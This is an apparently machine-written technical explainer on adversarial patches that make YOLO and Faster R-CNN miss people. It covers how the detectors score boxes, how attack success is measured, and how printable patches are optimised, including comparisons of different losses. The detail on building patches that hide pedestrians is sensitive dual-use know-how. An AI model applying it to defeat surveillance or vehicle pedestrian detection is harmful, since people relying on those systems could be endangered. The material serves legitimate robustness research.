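# Adversarial patches that make YOLO and Faster R-CNN miss objects

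## What a vanishing patch is and how YOLO and Faster R-CNN find objects

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) adjusted the pixels of a pattern by computer until YOLOv2, a popular detector, gave low scores to people who carried it. They then printed the pattern as a coloured square about 40 cm on a side and filmed people holding it in front of their bodies. YOLOv2 drew a box around a person without the square but not around a person holding it, although most of that person's body was still in plain view.

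Such a pattern is a vanishing patch, and its use is a vanishing attack, which aims to make the detector output no box for an object that is present. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a paper on defences, calls this a "hiding attack", and the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) calls it a "disappearance attack". *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) separates vanishing from fabrication, which makes the detector report objects that do not exist, and from mislabeling, which leaves the box in place and changes the label. A stop sign that the detector boxes but calls an umbrella has been mislabeled, though a car may still fail to stop for it.

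### One image through YOLO

YOLO is a one-stage detector, meaning that it predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. YOLOv2, described in *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016), shrinks an image of 416 × 416 pixels by a factor of 32 to a grid of 13 × 13 cells. Redmon and Farhadi chose 416 because it gives an odd number of cells along each side, and so a single cell at the centre, where large objects tend to be. At every cell the network scores five candidate boxes (also called anchors or priors), whose starting shapes came from clustering the boxes in the training data. That makes 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes for every image of this size, regardless of its content.

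For each candidate box, the network outputs four numbers, two for the position of its centre and two for its size. If the left edge of the cell is at position c on the grid and the network outputs u, the horizontal centre of the box is at c + σ(u), where σ is the logistic function. The vertical centre follows the same rule. Because σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, the centre cannot leave its cell. The other two numbers scale a starting shape. If that shape has width p and the network outputs v, the box has width p · exp(v), and the height is calculated the same way. The box can therefore extend far beyond its cell, so candidate boxes from several neighbouring cells can cover a person who fills a good part of the picture.

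The fifth number is the objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any class. In training, its target is the probability of an object multiplied by the intersection over union (IoU) of the box and the object, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The next numbers are the class scores, one per class, which estimate the probability of each class given that the box contains an object. Multiplying the objectness score by the person score gives the confidence that the box contains a person. For example, an objectness score of 0.9 and a person score of 0.95 give a confidence of about 0.86. If something lowers the objectness score to 0.1, the confidence can't exceed 0.1, however high the person score is.

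Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, kept this scheme and added finer grids, which help with small objects. For a 416-pixel image the grids measure 13, 26 and 52 cells on a side, as the review *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) sets out, with three candidate boxes at each position. The total is 3 × (169 + 676 + 2,704) = 10,647, more than twelve times the number in YOLOv2. Class scores in YOLOv3 are independent of one another, so one box can count as both "woman" and "person". (Some newer YOLO versions have no separate objectness score and rely on class scores alone.)

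Most of these boxes lie on background, and several of the others lie on the same person. Two filters reduce their number. The confidence threshold discards every box whose score is too low; Thys and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 when measuring how many alarms their patch would prevent. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then takes the highest-scoring box, deletes any others whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the boxes that are left. Ideally, one box per person remains.

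### The same scene through Faster R-CNN

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector. It first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) rescales every image so that its shorter side has 600 pixels. For a 1000 × 600 pixel photograph, the layers shared by both stages produce a feature map of about 60 × 40 positions. The region proposal network (RPN), a small network that slides over this map, considers nine candidate boxes at each position, in three sizes and three proportions. This gives 21,600 boxes, which Ren and colleagues round to 20,000.

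The region proposal network (RPN) gives each candidate box an objectness score and adjusts its coordinates. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) with an intersection-over-union (IoU) limit of 0.7 then leaves about 2,000 boxes. The system keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, up to 300 in the main tests, and discards the rest before classification.

A pooling step reduces the features under each surviving proposal to a fixed size, so that one classifier can handle both a narrow pedestrian and a wide bus. The second stage, which is the detector from the earlier paper *Fast R-CNN* (2015), then scores each proposal for every object class and for "background", and adjusts the box once more. A proposal classified as background produces no detection. A confidence threshold and a final round of NMS filter the rest.

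Faster R-CNN can thus miss a person at either stage, because no proposal on the person ranks high enough or because the classifier labels all the high-ranking ones as background. Chow and colleagues describe an attack on each stage. RAP lowers the objectness scores in the RPN, while DAG keeps the proposals but changes their labels. How much the ranking matters depends on how many proposals the system keeps. In an experiment on clean images, Ren and colleagues removed the objectness scores and drew proposals at random. Accuracy fell from 55.1% to 44.6% with 100 proposals, but only from 56.3% to 55.8% with 1,000. An attack that only scrambled the ranking would presumably achieve little against a system that keeps many proposals, since some proposal on the person would usually still reach the classifier.

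### Why all the boxes have to fail

An image classifier gives one set of scores for the whole picture, so an attacker only has to make a wrong class score highest. Hiding an object from a detector is harder because several candidate boxes can each report it. Suppose three overlapping boxes on a person have scores of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60, and the threshold is 0.4. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the 0.92 box and deletes the other two. If a patch lowers the 0.92 to 0.05, NMS keeps the 0.85 box instead, and the detector still reports the person. If the patch suppresses that box too, the 0.60 box remains. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of candidate boxes that overlap an object in the hundreds or thousands, and an attack must suppress all of them at once to hide the object.

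Training adds to the redundancy. Faster R-CNN treats every candidate box whose IoU with an object is above 0.7 as correct during training, so one person can have many correct boxes. YOLOv3 assigns a single candidate box to each object, but it does not penalise neighbouring boxes that overlap the object by more than half, so those can also score high.

In *DPatch* (2018), Liu, Yang and colleagues took a patch that makes image classifiers output "toaster" and pasted it into a scene of ordinary objects. Faster R-CNN still recognised everything around it. They attribute this to the roughly 20,000 regions that the detector generates "for classification". That figure is right for the region proposal network (RPN), but only a few hundred of those regions reach the classifier. The demonstration is also weaker than it looks, because nobody had optimised the toaster patch against a detector.

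The many candidate boxes are not independent, however, because one network computes all of them from overlapping parts of the image. The part of the image that can influence a given output is its receptive field, and in the larger of the two networks that Ren and colleagues tested, each RPN output has a receptive field 228 pixels wide. A patch on a person's chest can therefore fall within the receptive fields of many of the boxes that might otherwise report that person. Chow and colleagues tested an attack that alters every pixel slightly, by about 3% of the brightness range. After ten steps of optimisation, the accuracy of a YOLOv3 model fell from 83.43% to 0.56%. The attack did not use a patch and aimed to cause errors of any kind, but it shows that having thousands of candidate boxes is not enough to protect a detector.

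### Measuring whether the object is gone

Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Both depend on the confidence threshold, so researchers vary the threshold from 0 to 1, record precision at each level of recall, and take the mean. This mean is the average precision (AP) for one class. The mean of AP over all classes is mAP, the "accuracy" in the figures above.

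AP is a sensible way to rank detectors. For a vanishing attack it can mislead in both directions, since, as Redmon and Farhadi complain in the YOLOv3 paper, all that counts is the order of the boxes within each class. Consider a test set with a single person in it, and a detector that runs at a threshold of 0.5:

| Case | Person boxes, by score | AP | Recall at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | correct 0.90 | 1.00 | 100% |
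| Patch adds two false boxes above the correct one | false 0.97, false 0.95, correct 0.90 | 0.33 | 100% |
| Patch adds two false boxes below the correct one | correct 0.90, false 0.70, false 0.60 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Patch lowers the correct box | correct 0.30 | 1.00 | 0% |

In the second case, AP drops by two thirds even though the detector still finds the person, because the correct box ranks third and precision at full recall is therefore one in three. False boxes ranked below the correct one do not lower AP, because detections after full recall do not count towards it, as *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) documents. In the last case, the attack succeeds but AP does not reflect this, because the correct box still ranks first.

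Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, make the same argument and ran into the problem in their own experiments. Their first patches hid real faces but came to look like faces themselves, and the detector reported the patches with higher scores than the real faces had. Wu and colleagues found that adversarial clothing lowered AP more than it hid people, because the detectors tended to put several fragmentary boxes on wearers they still detected. AP also falls when boxes are slightly misplaced. Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, shifted a model's boxes by one pixel and saw mAP fall by 8.4%. A fall in AP is therefore evidence that a patch disturbs the detector, but recall at a stated threshold is the better measure of whether the object has vanished.

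Papers define attack success rate differently. Chow and colleagues take the objects that the detector found in the clean images and count those that no box in the attacked image overlaps by at least a set IoU. They ignore labels, so an object that keeps its box but gets a new label does not count as hidden. Wu and colleagues count a success only if the detector draws no box for the person, and they call a box over less than half of the person a "partial success". If a detector boxes only someone's legs, the attack fully succeeds under Chow and colleagues' rule (with an IoU limit of 0.5) but only partly succeeds under Wu and colleagues' rule. The confidence threshold can matter even more. Yang and colleagues set theirs at 0.99 to avoid false alarms, so a face with a score of 0.98 counts as hidden.

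Any patch on an object also covers part of it, and covering alone makes a detector somewhat less accurate. Researchers measure this loss with control patches of the same size that have a plain, random or upside-down pattern. With a version of Faster R-CNN, Wu and colleagues recorded an AP for people of 82.2% without a patch, 50.0% with a grey patch and 23.5% with the patch they had optimised against that detector, so more than half of the fall occurred with plain grey. Thys and colleagues found that YOLOv2 had a recall of 87.14% with a square of random noise and 26.46% with their best patch, so covering explains little of their result. An upside-down copy is a stricter control because it keeps the colours and textures of the optimised patch and changes only their arrangement. When Wu and colleagues held a printed patch upside down, it worked poorly, which suggests that the attack depends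 on the particular pattern and that a busy or colourful one would not be enough.

Results also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how each score would change with each pixel. A black-box attacker has neither and usually optimises the patch against another detector, hoping it will also work on the target. Attacks can be far less effective on a detector they weren't optimised against. Chow and colleagues' whole-image attack, computed on Faster R-CNN, cut that detector's mAP from 67.37% to 2.64%, but the same altered images lowered the mAP of SSD300, a one-stage detector, only from 76.11% to 75.80%.

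## How a patch is optimised

Training a neural network normally means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit a set of images. To compute a patch, the attacker freezes the weights and adjusts pixels instead. Most published attacks solve some version of the same problem:

minimise over P: E[ L( f( A(P, I, t) ) ) ] + α · NPS(P) + β · TV(P), with every value in P between 0 and 1

P is the patch, a grid of pixels, each with a red, green and blue value. I is a random image from a training set, and t is a random transformation, such as a 7-degree rotation with a 10% loss of brightness. The function A pastes the transformed patch into the image, and f is the detector with its weights frozen. L is the detection loss, which falls as the detector's scores for the target fall (the score used varies between papers). E is the expectation, the average over all images and transformations. The last two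 terms penalise colours that a printer can't produce and texture too fine for a camera to record. Thys and colleagues chose the weights of these two terms, α and β, by experiment.

The patch that Wu and colleagues optimised has 250 × 150 pixels, roughly the proportions of a torso, so P contains 112,500 adjustable values.

### The function that pastes the patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, defined the pasting function for attacks on image classifiers. Earlier attacks mostly added a faint change to every pixel of a picture. Brown and colleagues replaced a small region completely and left the rest alone. In symbols:

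A(P, I, t) = (1 − M) · I + M · t(P)

The mask M is 1 at every pixel the patch covers and 0 everywhere else, and t(P) is the patch after rotation, resizing and placement on a canvas the size of the image. Pixels where M is 0 keep their original values. The mask does not have to be square. *DPAttack* (2020) uses the same formula with masks shaped like grids or asteroids, which spread a small number of altered pixels across an object.

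One photograph may contain several people at different sizes, so Wu and colleagues' version of A, the function that applies the patch, puts a rescaled copy on every person in the image. On a distant person, the copy might measure only 50 × 30 pixels. Linear interpolation computes each of those 1,500 pixels from at most four pixels of the patch, so at least 84% of the patch has no influence on that copy.

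### One iteration

Thys and colleagues first run the detector on unaltered photographs and record the boxes it draws around people. The program uses these boxes to place the patch, so the attacker needs no hand-labelled data and can use any video with people in it. The same boxes serve as the correct answers when recall is measured, so people the detector missed from the start do not count, and its recall without a patch is exactly 100% in their results.

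The program then draws a random transformation, pastes the patch at a fixed position relative to each box, and runs the detector again on a batch of patched images. It computes the loss from the new scores. It then uses backpropagation, the standard method for finding how a network's output depends on its weights, to work back through the frozen network and the pasting function and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each patch pixel. If the patch appears on three people, each pixel's gradient combines contributions from all three. These can conflict, because a brighter pixel may lower one person's score and raise another's.

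The optimisation only works if every step between the patch and the loss has a usable gradient. Faster R-CNN prunes its proposals by non-maximum suppression (NMS), which does not have one. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018), an attack that makes Faster R-CNN mislabel stop signs, uses an approximation. Each iteration runs the region proposal network (RPN) to produce new proposals, treats those that survive pruning as constants, and sends the gradient only through the classifier's outputs for them. Chen and colleagues did not prove that this converges, but found that it worked well enough in practice. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by computing their loss from the raw scores of all candidate boxes, before any pruning.

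Finally, the program changes each pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. Without clipping, a value could reach 1.3, for example, which no screen or printer can reproduce. Lee and Kolter (2019) pointed out in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* that DPatch left out this step. Chen and colleagues use a change of variable instead. They optimise an unrestricted number z and set the pixel to tanh(z), which always lies between −1 and 1, the colour range of their detector. But this shrinks the gradient near the ends of the range, to about 2% of its original size at a pixel value of 0.99.

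### Signed gradients and Adam

There are two common ways to turn the gradient g into a change of the patch. Lee and Kolter use only its sign:

P ← clip( P − η · sign(g) )

Lee and Kolter maximise the detector's training loss, so their version of the step has a plus sign. Each step moves every pixel value with a non-zero gradient by the same amount, η, however much that value affects the loss. They started with η = 0.1, a tenth of the full brightness range, and reduced it by 5% every 5,000 iterations. After 300,000 iterations, η was about 0.005, slightly more than one level on the usual 256-level scale. Because the loss has many local optima, they repeated the process from five random starting patches and kept the best result.

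Thys and colleagues and Wu and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that is also standard for training networks. Adam keeps a running mean m of recent gradients and a running mean v of their squares, and changes the patch by

P ← P − η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a pixel's gradient is 0.01 in every iteration, then m and √v are both 0.01 and the step is η, the same as with the signed update. If the gradient alternates between 0.01 and −0.01, m is close to zero and Adam hardly moves the pixel, while the plain signed update keeps pushing it back and forth. Gradients often alternate in this way when every batch contains new people and new transformations. Lee and Kolter dampened the jitter by other means, with momentum (which carries part of earlier steps into the next one) and with the shrinking η. Their attack also differs from the other two in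 its loss and in where it puts the patch, so the published results do not reveal which update rule is better.

### Expectation over transformation

A pattern that fools a network from one exact viewpoint often stops working when the camera moves slightly. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom et al., 2017) introduced expectation over transformation (EoT) to deal with this. The attacker chooses a distribution of transformations and minimises the average loss over it. This average can't be computed exactly, so each iteration samples transformations and averages their gradients. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library for testing attacks and defences, implements EoT as a wrapper around a classifier.

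Brightening a certain pixel might lower the detector's score for a person by 0.02 when the patch is upright but raise it by 0.03 when the patch tilts by 15 degrees. An attacker who trains only on upright patches will brighten the pixel. With both views in equal proportion, brightening it raises the score by 0.005 on average, so training with expectation over transformation (EoT) darkens it. The final patch is therefore somewhat weaker in any single view than a patch made for that view.

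The usual transformations imitate what happens between the printer and the detector. Rotation and scaling simulate the camera's angle and distance, changes in brightness and contrast simulate different lighting, and random noise simulates noise from the camera's sensor. Thys and colleagues rotate the patch by up to 20 degrees either way. Lee and Kolter rotate it by up to 10 degrees in the plane of the image and 5 degrees out of it, scale it to between 80 and 120 pixels, and multiply its brightness by a factor between 0.4 and 1.6.

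Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, found that their first patterns for stop signs failed once the sign moved from its original place in the picture, so they began to place and rotate the sign at random in every round of optimisation. One reason they give is that a moved object falls into other grid cells, which use different network weights. This is doubtful for YOLOv2, which is fully convolutional and applies the same weights at every cell. But moving the object does change how it lines up with the grid and what surrounds it, and they also mention the surroundings.

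Cloth needs a more flexible transformation, because a shirt wrinkles differently with every step. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt!*, printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed people walking in it, and tracked the corners of the squares from frame to frame. A thin-plate spline then turns the movement of these control points into a smooth displacement of every pixel. For a pixel at position (x, y), the displacement in one direction is

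Δ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ · U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r

where rᵢ is the distance from the pixel to control point i. The first three terms describe a shift, stretch or tilt of the whole shirt, and the sum adds the local bending. The coefficients come from fitting the formula to the tracked corners.

Xu and colleagues apply their transformations in a physically sensible order. They warp the pattern, cut it to the region of the shirt and convert its colours to printed ones. They then rotate, scale and blur the person and the shirt together, and finally change the brightness of the whole frame. This way, a wrinkle moves only the pattern, while a tilted camera moves the wearer as well. Xu and colleagues report a clear gain from the warps, but Wu and colleagues report a loss.

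Widening the range of transformations does not always improve a patch. Athalye and colleagues observe that a wider range requires a larger change to the image, and at the extreme, no pattern could survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. Wu and colleagues found that thin-plate warps hurt their patch, and they suspect that the warps made the optimisation harder.

### Printable colours and smooth texture

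The non-printability score measures how far the colours of the patch are from those a printer can produce:

NPS(P) = Σ min |p − c|

The sum runs over all pixels p of the patch, and the minimum over a list of printable colours c. A pixel whose colour is on the list adds nothing. If the darkest black a printer can print has a brightness of 0.1, a pixel with brightness 0 adds 0.1. Without this term, the optimisation may rely on saturated colours that look duller on paper.

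Eykholt and colleagues distinguish colours outside the printer's range from colours within it that print as a different shade. The non-printability score addresses only the first kind. Xu and colleagues dropped the score because its weight was hard to choose and its abrupt changes of slope made optimisation difficult. Instead, they printed a palette, compared 960 pairs of digital and printed colours, and fitted a quadratic formula that predicts the printed colour from the digital one. Athalye and colleagues could not rely on a fixed formula because their 3D printer's colours varied from one print to the next, so they added random colour errors to the EoT transformations.

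Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(P) = Σ √( (Pᵢ,ⱼ − Pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (Pᵢ,ⱼ − Pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

The sum runs over all rows i and columns j. In a chessboard of single black and white pixels, each pixel away from the edge adds √2 to the sum, while a uniform grey adds nothing. A camera a few metres away may record both as the same grey, so an attack that depended on the chessboard would fail at that distance. The penalty favours larger shapes, which remain visible from there.

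Eykholt and colleagues had earlier limited the overall size of their changes with a norm, which ignores how the changes are arranged. The resulting patterns were pixelated and worked less well from further away, and adding a total variation penalty increased their range. Wu and colleagues have another reason for the penalty. The pasting function shrinks the patch, so some of its pixels almost never reach the detector. These pixels would keep their random starting values if the penalty didn't pull them towards their neighbours. Wu and colleagues kept the penalty's weight small. Too large a weight would turn the patch into a single flat colour, which has a total variation of zero, making it the same as a plain control patch.

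### Universal patches, per-image patches and black-box search

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, used "universal" for a single faint pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most images it is added to. A patch trained on many images is universal in the same sense, because a single P is chosen to minimise an average over all of them. A per-image attack such as *DPAttack* solves a separate optimisation problem for each image and can exploit details that occur only in that image.

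A simple example has two photographs, each showing one person, and three possible patterns. The first pattern lowers the detector's confidence score for the person to 0.05 in one photograph but only to 0.60 in the other. The second does the reverse, and the third gives scores of 0.20 and 0.25. A per-image attacker uses the best pattern for each photograph and gets 0.05 both times. A universal attacker has to use one pattern for both photographs and chooses the third. Its scores are higher than 0.05, but it still hides both people if the detection threshold is 0.4. It may also work on photographs not used in training, though only a test on new photographs can establish that.

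A universal patch generally has to be larger than one made for a single image. Brown and colleagues contrast their patches, which had to be much larger, with an attack that fooled a classifier on most images by changing a single pixel out of 1,024. The comparison exaggerates how much extra area universality requires, because the one-pixel attack could aim for any wrong label, while their patches had to produce a chosen label at any position, angle and size. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations were not inherently better at withstanding transformations than perturbations for single images. A patch for real use therefore has to be optimised for its average effect over both images and transformations.

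The average can also cover several detectors. Wu and colleagues add up the losses from two or three. Xu and colleagues give more weight to whichever detector the patch currently works least well against, so that success against an easy detector doesn't hide failure against a hard one.

The methods above require access to the detector's gradients. A black-box attacker, who can only submit images and read the scores, has to estimate the gradients or search without them. One way to estimate them is to add a faint random pattern to the patch and query the detector, then subtract the pattern from the original patch and query again. The average of many such patterns, each weighted by the difference in score, approximates the gradient. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, combine updates of this kind with a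 search for the best position, and enlarge the patch only when progress stalls. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, do without gradients and search among the pictures that an image-generating network can produce, which also makes the patch look more natural. Either approach could be used to make a patch for one image or for many.

### Why a low training loss is not enough

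The training loss is an average, but a detector applies its threshold to each box separately. If a patch lowers one person's score to 0.05 and another's to 0.55, the mean is 0.30, but a detector with a threshold of 0.4 still reports the second person. The loss is also computed only on images into which a program has pasted the patch. MohajerAnsari and colleagues criticise evaluations for often mixing up robustness to simulated transformations with success on untransformed images. They report the two separately, though both are measured without printing the patch or photographing it.

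Athalye and colleagues state that EoT gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution, and that the distribution for a physical object can only be approximate. They used EoT to make a 3D-printed turtle and baseball meant to fool a classifier. In 100 photographs of each, the classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle 82 times and the baseball as an espresso 59 times. The method can thus work on real objects, but its success rate had to be measured with photographs and differed between two objects made in the same way.

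## Which detector score the patch is trained to lower

A detector produces thousands of scores for each image, and the detection loss L must reduce them to one number that falls as the object becomes harder to detect. When Thys and colleagues changed only this loss, the share of people that YOLOv2 still detected ranged from 26% to 78%.

In the formulas below, oᵢ is the objectness score of candidate box i and sᵢ is its person score, both between 0 and 1. The confidence that the box contains a person is oᵢ · sᵢ. Each formula gives the loss for one image.

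### Objectness, class score and their product

Thys and colleagues tried three losses:

L_obj = max oᵢ

L_cls = max sᵢ

L_prod = max (oᵢ · sᵢ)

Each maximum is taken over all candidate boxes in the image. If any of the three is below the confidence threshold, the detector outputs no "person" box. Only a low L_obj also guarantees that it outputs no box of another class, because the detector multiplies every class score by objectness.

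Suppose a box has an objectness score of 0.9 and a person score of 0.95, which gives a confidence of 0.855 for "person". A patch lowers the person score to 0.3 and raises the "teddy bear" score to 0.6. The class loss falls from 0.95 to 0.3 and the product loss from 0.855 to 0.27, but the detector still reports the box if its threshold is 0.4, because the confidence for "teddy bear" is now 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The person is mislabeled, not hidden. The objectness loss is still 0.9, so an attacker minimizing that loss would keep changing the patch.

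Thys and colleagues found that lowering the class score tended to make YOLOv2 report the patch as some other class. YOLOv2 is prone to this because its class scores for a box always sum to 1, so lowering the "person" score raises others. The best-known example, though, is a patch they trained with the product loss, which came to look like a teddy bear, and that class overpowered "person". They warn that such a patch transfers less well to detectors whose training data contained no teddy bears. The patch trained with the objectness loss was less tied to any one class.

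Minimising the product can lead to relabelling because the product falls when either factor falls. Detectors squash each raw score into the range from 0 to 1, and a squashed score p changes by about p(1 − p) per unit of change in the raw score. In the example, the product initially changes by 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.086 per unit of raw objectness and by 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.043 per unit of the raw person score, so the gradient is twice as large for objectness. If the detector were surer that there was an object (0.99) and less sure that it was a person (0.7), the gradient would be thirty times larger for the person score than for objectness. Training on the product therefore mainly lowers whichever score is less certain, and when that is the class score, the detector may keep the box and give it a different label.

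The objectness loss has a different weakness because it does not depend on the object's class. In a photograph of a person next to a bus, the highest objectness score may belong to the bus. A patch on the person has little effect on that score, so the photograph contributes almost nothing to training. Multiplying objectness by the person score avoids this because the bus's person score is close to zero.

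### The comparison on YOLOv2

For their comparison, Thys and colleagues used a YOLOv2 model trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes. They pasted each patch onto people in the test images of INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, applying the same random transformations as in training. They did the same with a square of random noise.

| Patch | Recall at a threshold of 0.4 | People missed |
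|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Random noise | 87.14% | 12.86% |
| Trained with the class loss | 77.58% | 22.42% |
| Trained with the product loss | 39.31% | 60.69% |
| Trained with the objectness loss | 26.46% | 73.54% |

For every 100 people, the patch trained to lower the class score hid fewer than 10 more than plain noise did. The patch trained to lower objectness beat the one trained to lower the product of objectness and class score by about 13 points, and it also gave the lowest average precision (AP).

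Relabelling, the obvious explanation for the class loss's poor result, may be the wrong one. Thys and colleagues do not state whether a person detected as a teddy bear counts as found. If only "person" boxes count, relabelling would have lowered recall, so the class loss must have failed for another reason, such as leaving many person scores above the threshold.

The comparison covers one detector and one set of test images. Using the detector's own clean boxes as the correct answers shouldn't favour any of the losses, but it means the percentages don't measure recall against human labels. Each loss also has only one figure, with no indication of how much it would vary if the training were repeated. This could matter, since two patches trained with the product loss looked different from each other, and Thys and colleagues describe only one as a teddy bear. The gap between 26% and 78% is probably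 too large to be an accident of training, but the gap between objectness and the product is less certain.

### Pushing on one box or on all of them

A maximum depends on a single box. In a photograph of three people, only the highest-scoring box on one of them determines the loss, and the others have to wait until that box has fallen below theirs. Wu and colleagues instead add up a penalty over all candidate boxes:

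L_hinge = Σ max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)²

Sᵢ is a raw score, which is positive when the detector classifies the box as occupied and negative otherwise. Wu and colleagues use the objectness score for two-stage detectors and the strength of the "person" class for one-stage detectors. The penalty is a squared hinge, which is zero for any score below −1 and rises with the square of the distance above that point.

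Three boxes on one person might have raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −3. Their squared-hinge penalties are 3² = 9, 1.5² = 2.25 and 0, so the loss is 11.25. For scores above −1, the slope is 2(Sᵢ + 1), which is 6 for the first box and 3 for the second, so training pushes both scores down. The third score is already below −1, so its slope is 0. The maximum loss is 2.0, and it pushes down only the first box's score. If that score drops to −1 while the second stays at 0.5, the detector still reports the person.

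Wu and colleagues ignore scores below −1 to avoid wasting the "capacity" of the patch on boxes that the detector will discard anyway. With a maximum loss, the patch is still trained to lower the highest raw score in the image even when that score is −8. In practice, the two losses may differ less than in the example, because the scores of neighbouring boxes depend on much of the same patch, so a change that lowers one often lowers the others too.

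The position of the hinge also matters. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame*, write the attack they defend against as max(S, 0), which puts the hinge at zero. If a logistic function converts the raw scores, as it does for objectness in YOLO, a raw score of −0.2 becomes 0.45. That is still above a threshold of 0.4, but the loss is already zero, so training no longer lowers the score. Wu and colleagues' hinge at −1 corresponds to 0.27, which leaves a margin below that threshold.

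The loss can also be the mean confidence of all "person" boxes above a threshold, as in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026). This trains the patch to lower the score of every box still above the threshold, but the mean can rise when the attack makes progress. If two boxes score 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7. If the patch then pushes the weaker box below the threshold, the mean rises to 0.9.

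Wu and colleagues trained a patch against YOLOv2 with a loss that uses the strength of the "person" class. The patch cut the detector's AP for people from 63.6% to 10.7%, compared with 48.0% for a grey patch. This suggests that the class loss Thys and colleagues tried in 2019 did badly because of how they used the class scores, not because class scores are useless for hiding people. However, the two experiments differ in patch size, test images and measure, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

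### Losses that move or shrink the box

Some attacks also try to make the detector misplace its boxes by lowering the overlap (IoU) between a predicted box and the person's original box. This does not work on its own. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried it in a pilot experiment in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* and could not hide a person even in a single image. The overlap dropped to around 0.6, but the confidence stayed high, so the detector still drew a box, though a less accurate one.

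They therefore multiply all three quantities:

L_box = max ( oᵢ · sᵢ · IoU(bᵢ, g) )

Here bᵢ is the predicted box and g is the largest person box that the detector found in the clean image. The maximum runs over the ten boxes with the highest person confidence. Cao and colleagues choose the largest person because that person is usually closest to the car, and because their measure counts an image as a success if at least one person has vanished, meaning that no predicted box touches them.

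They include the overlap because a loss based on scores alone may suppress the well-placed boxes and leave poorly placed ones with moderate confidence. The formula may not solve this problem. Suppose one box has a confidence of 0.6 and an overlap of 0.9, and another has a confidence of 0.7 and an overlap of 0.3. Their products are 0.54 and 0.21, so the loss acts on the first box and not the second, which is the kind of leftover box that keeps a person from counting as hidden. The product loss without the overlap would act on the second box first.

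Cao and colleagues built their attack on T-SEA, which lowers objectness alone, and got better results. With patches trained and tested on YOLOv2, the share of images in which someone went completely undetected rose from 67.18% to 71.28%. But they changed the training images as well as the loss, padding some so that people took up less of the picture. They tested the loss separately on YOLOv3, comparing the overlap alone, the overlap with each score, and the overlap with both scores, which was the strongest. Because every version included the overlap, the test shows that an overlap loss works better with both scores, but not whether adding the overlap improves a loss based only on scores.

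Yan and colleagues add a loss aimed at non-maximum suppression (NMS). For every pair among the most confident boxes, it is

L_nms = log(1 + exp(IoU(bᵢ, bⱼ) − τ)) · cᵢ · cⱼ

averaged over the pairs, where c is the confidence of a box and τ is the overlap above which NMS deletes the weaker of two boxes. Yan and colleagues explain that this either spreads the boxes out or makes them overlap enough to suppress each other. The formula rewards only spreading, because it always falls when the overlap falls. Take two boxes with a confidence of 0.8 each and a limit τ of 0.5. At an overlap of 0.7, the loss is 0.51 and NMS deletes one of them. At an overlap of 0.3, the loss is only 0.38, but both boxes survive, and the detector now reports the person twice. The term can still help to hide someone by lowering the two confidences, which the other losses already do.

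In Yan and colleagues' tests on YOLOv5, removing any one of the three losses (for confidence, overlap with the person, and NMS) weakened the attack. They measured this by mean average precision (mAP), which also falls when a detector draws extra or misplaced boxes, so the result is weak evidence that the overlap and NMS losses make the detector miss people.

### The two stages of Faster R-CNN

An attack on Faster R-CNN needs a different loss for each stage. For the region proposal network (RPN), Wu and colleagues use the squared hinge above, summed over its candidate boxes. For the second stage, the natural loss treats "background" as the correct answer for every proposal on the person:

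L_bg = − Σ log qᵣ

where qᵣ is the probability that the classifier gives to "background" for proposal r. Suppose these probabilities are 0.80 for "person", 0.05 for "teddy bear" and 0.15 for "background". The loss for this proposal is −log 0.15 = 1.90. A patch that moves 0.60 from "person" to "teddy bear" leaves the loss at 1.90. If the patch raises "background" to 0.90, the loss falls to 0.11. Relabelling therefore gains the attacker nothing, unlike with a loss that only lowers the person score.

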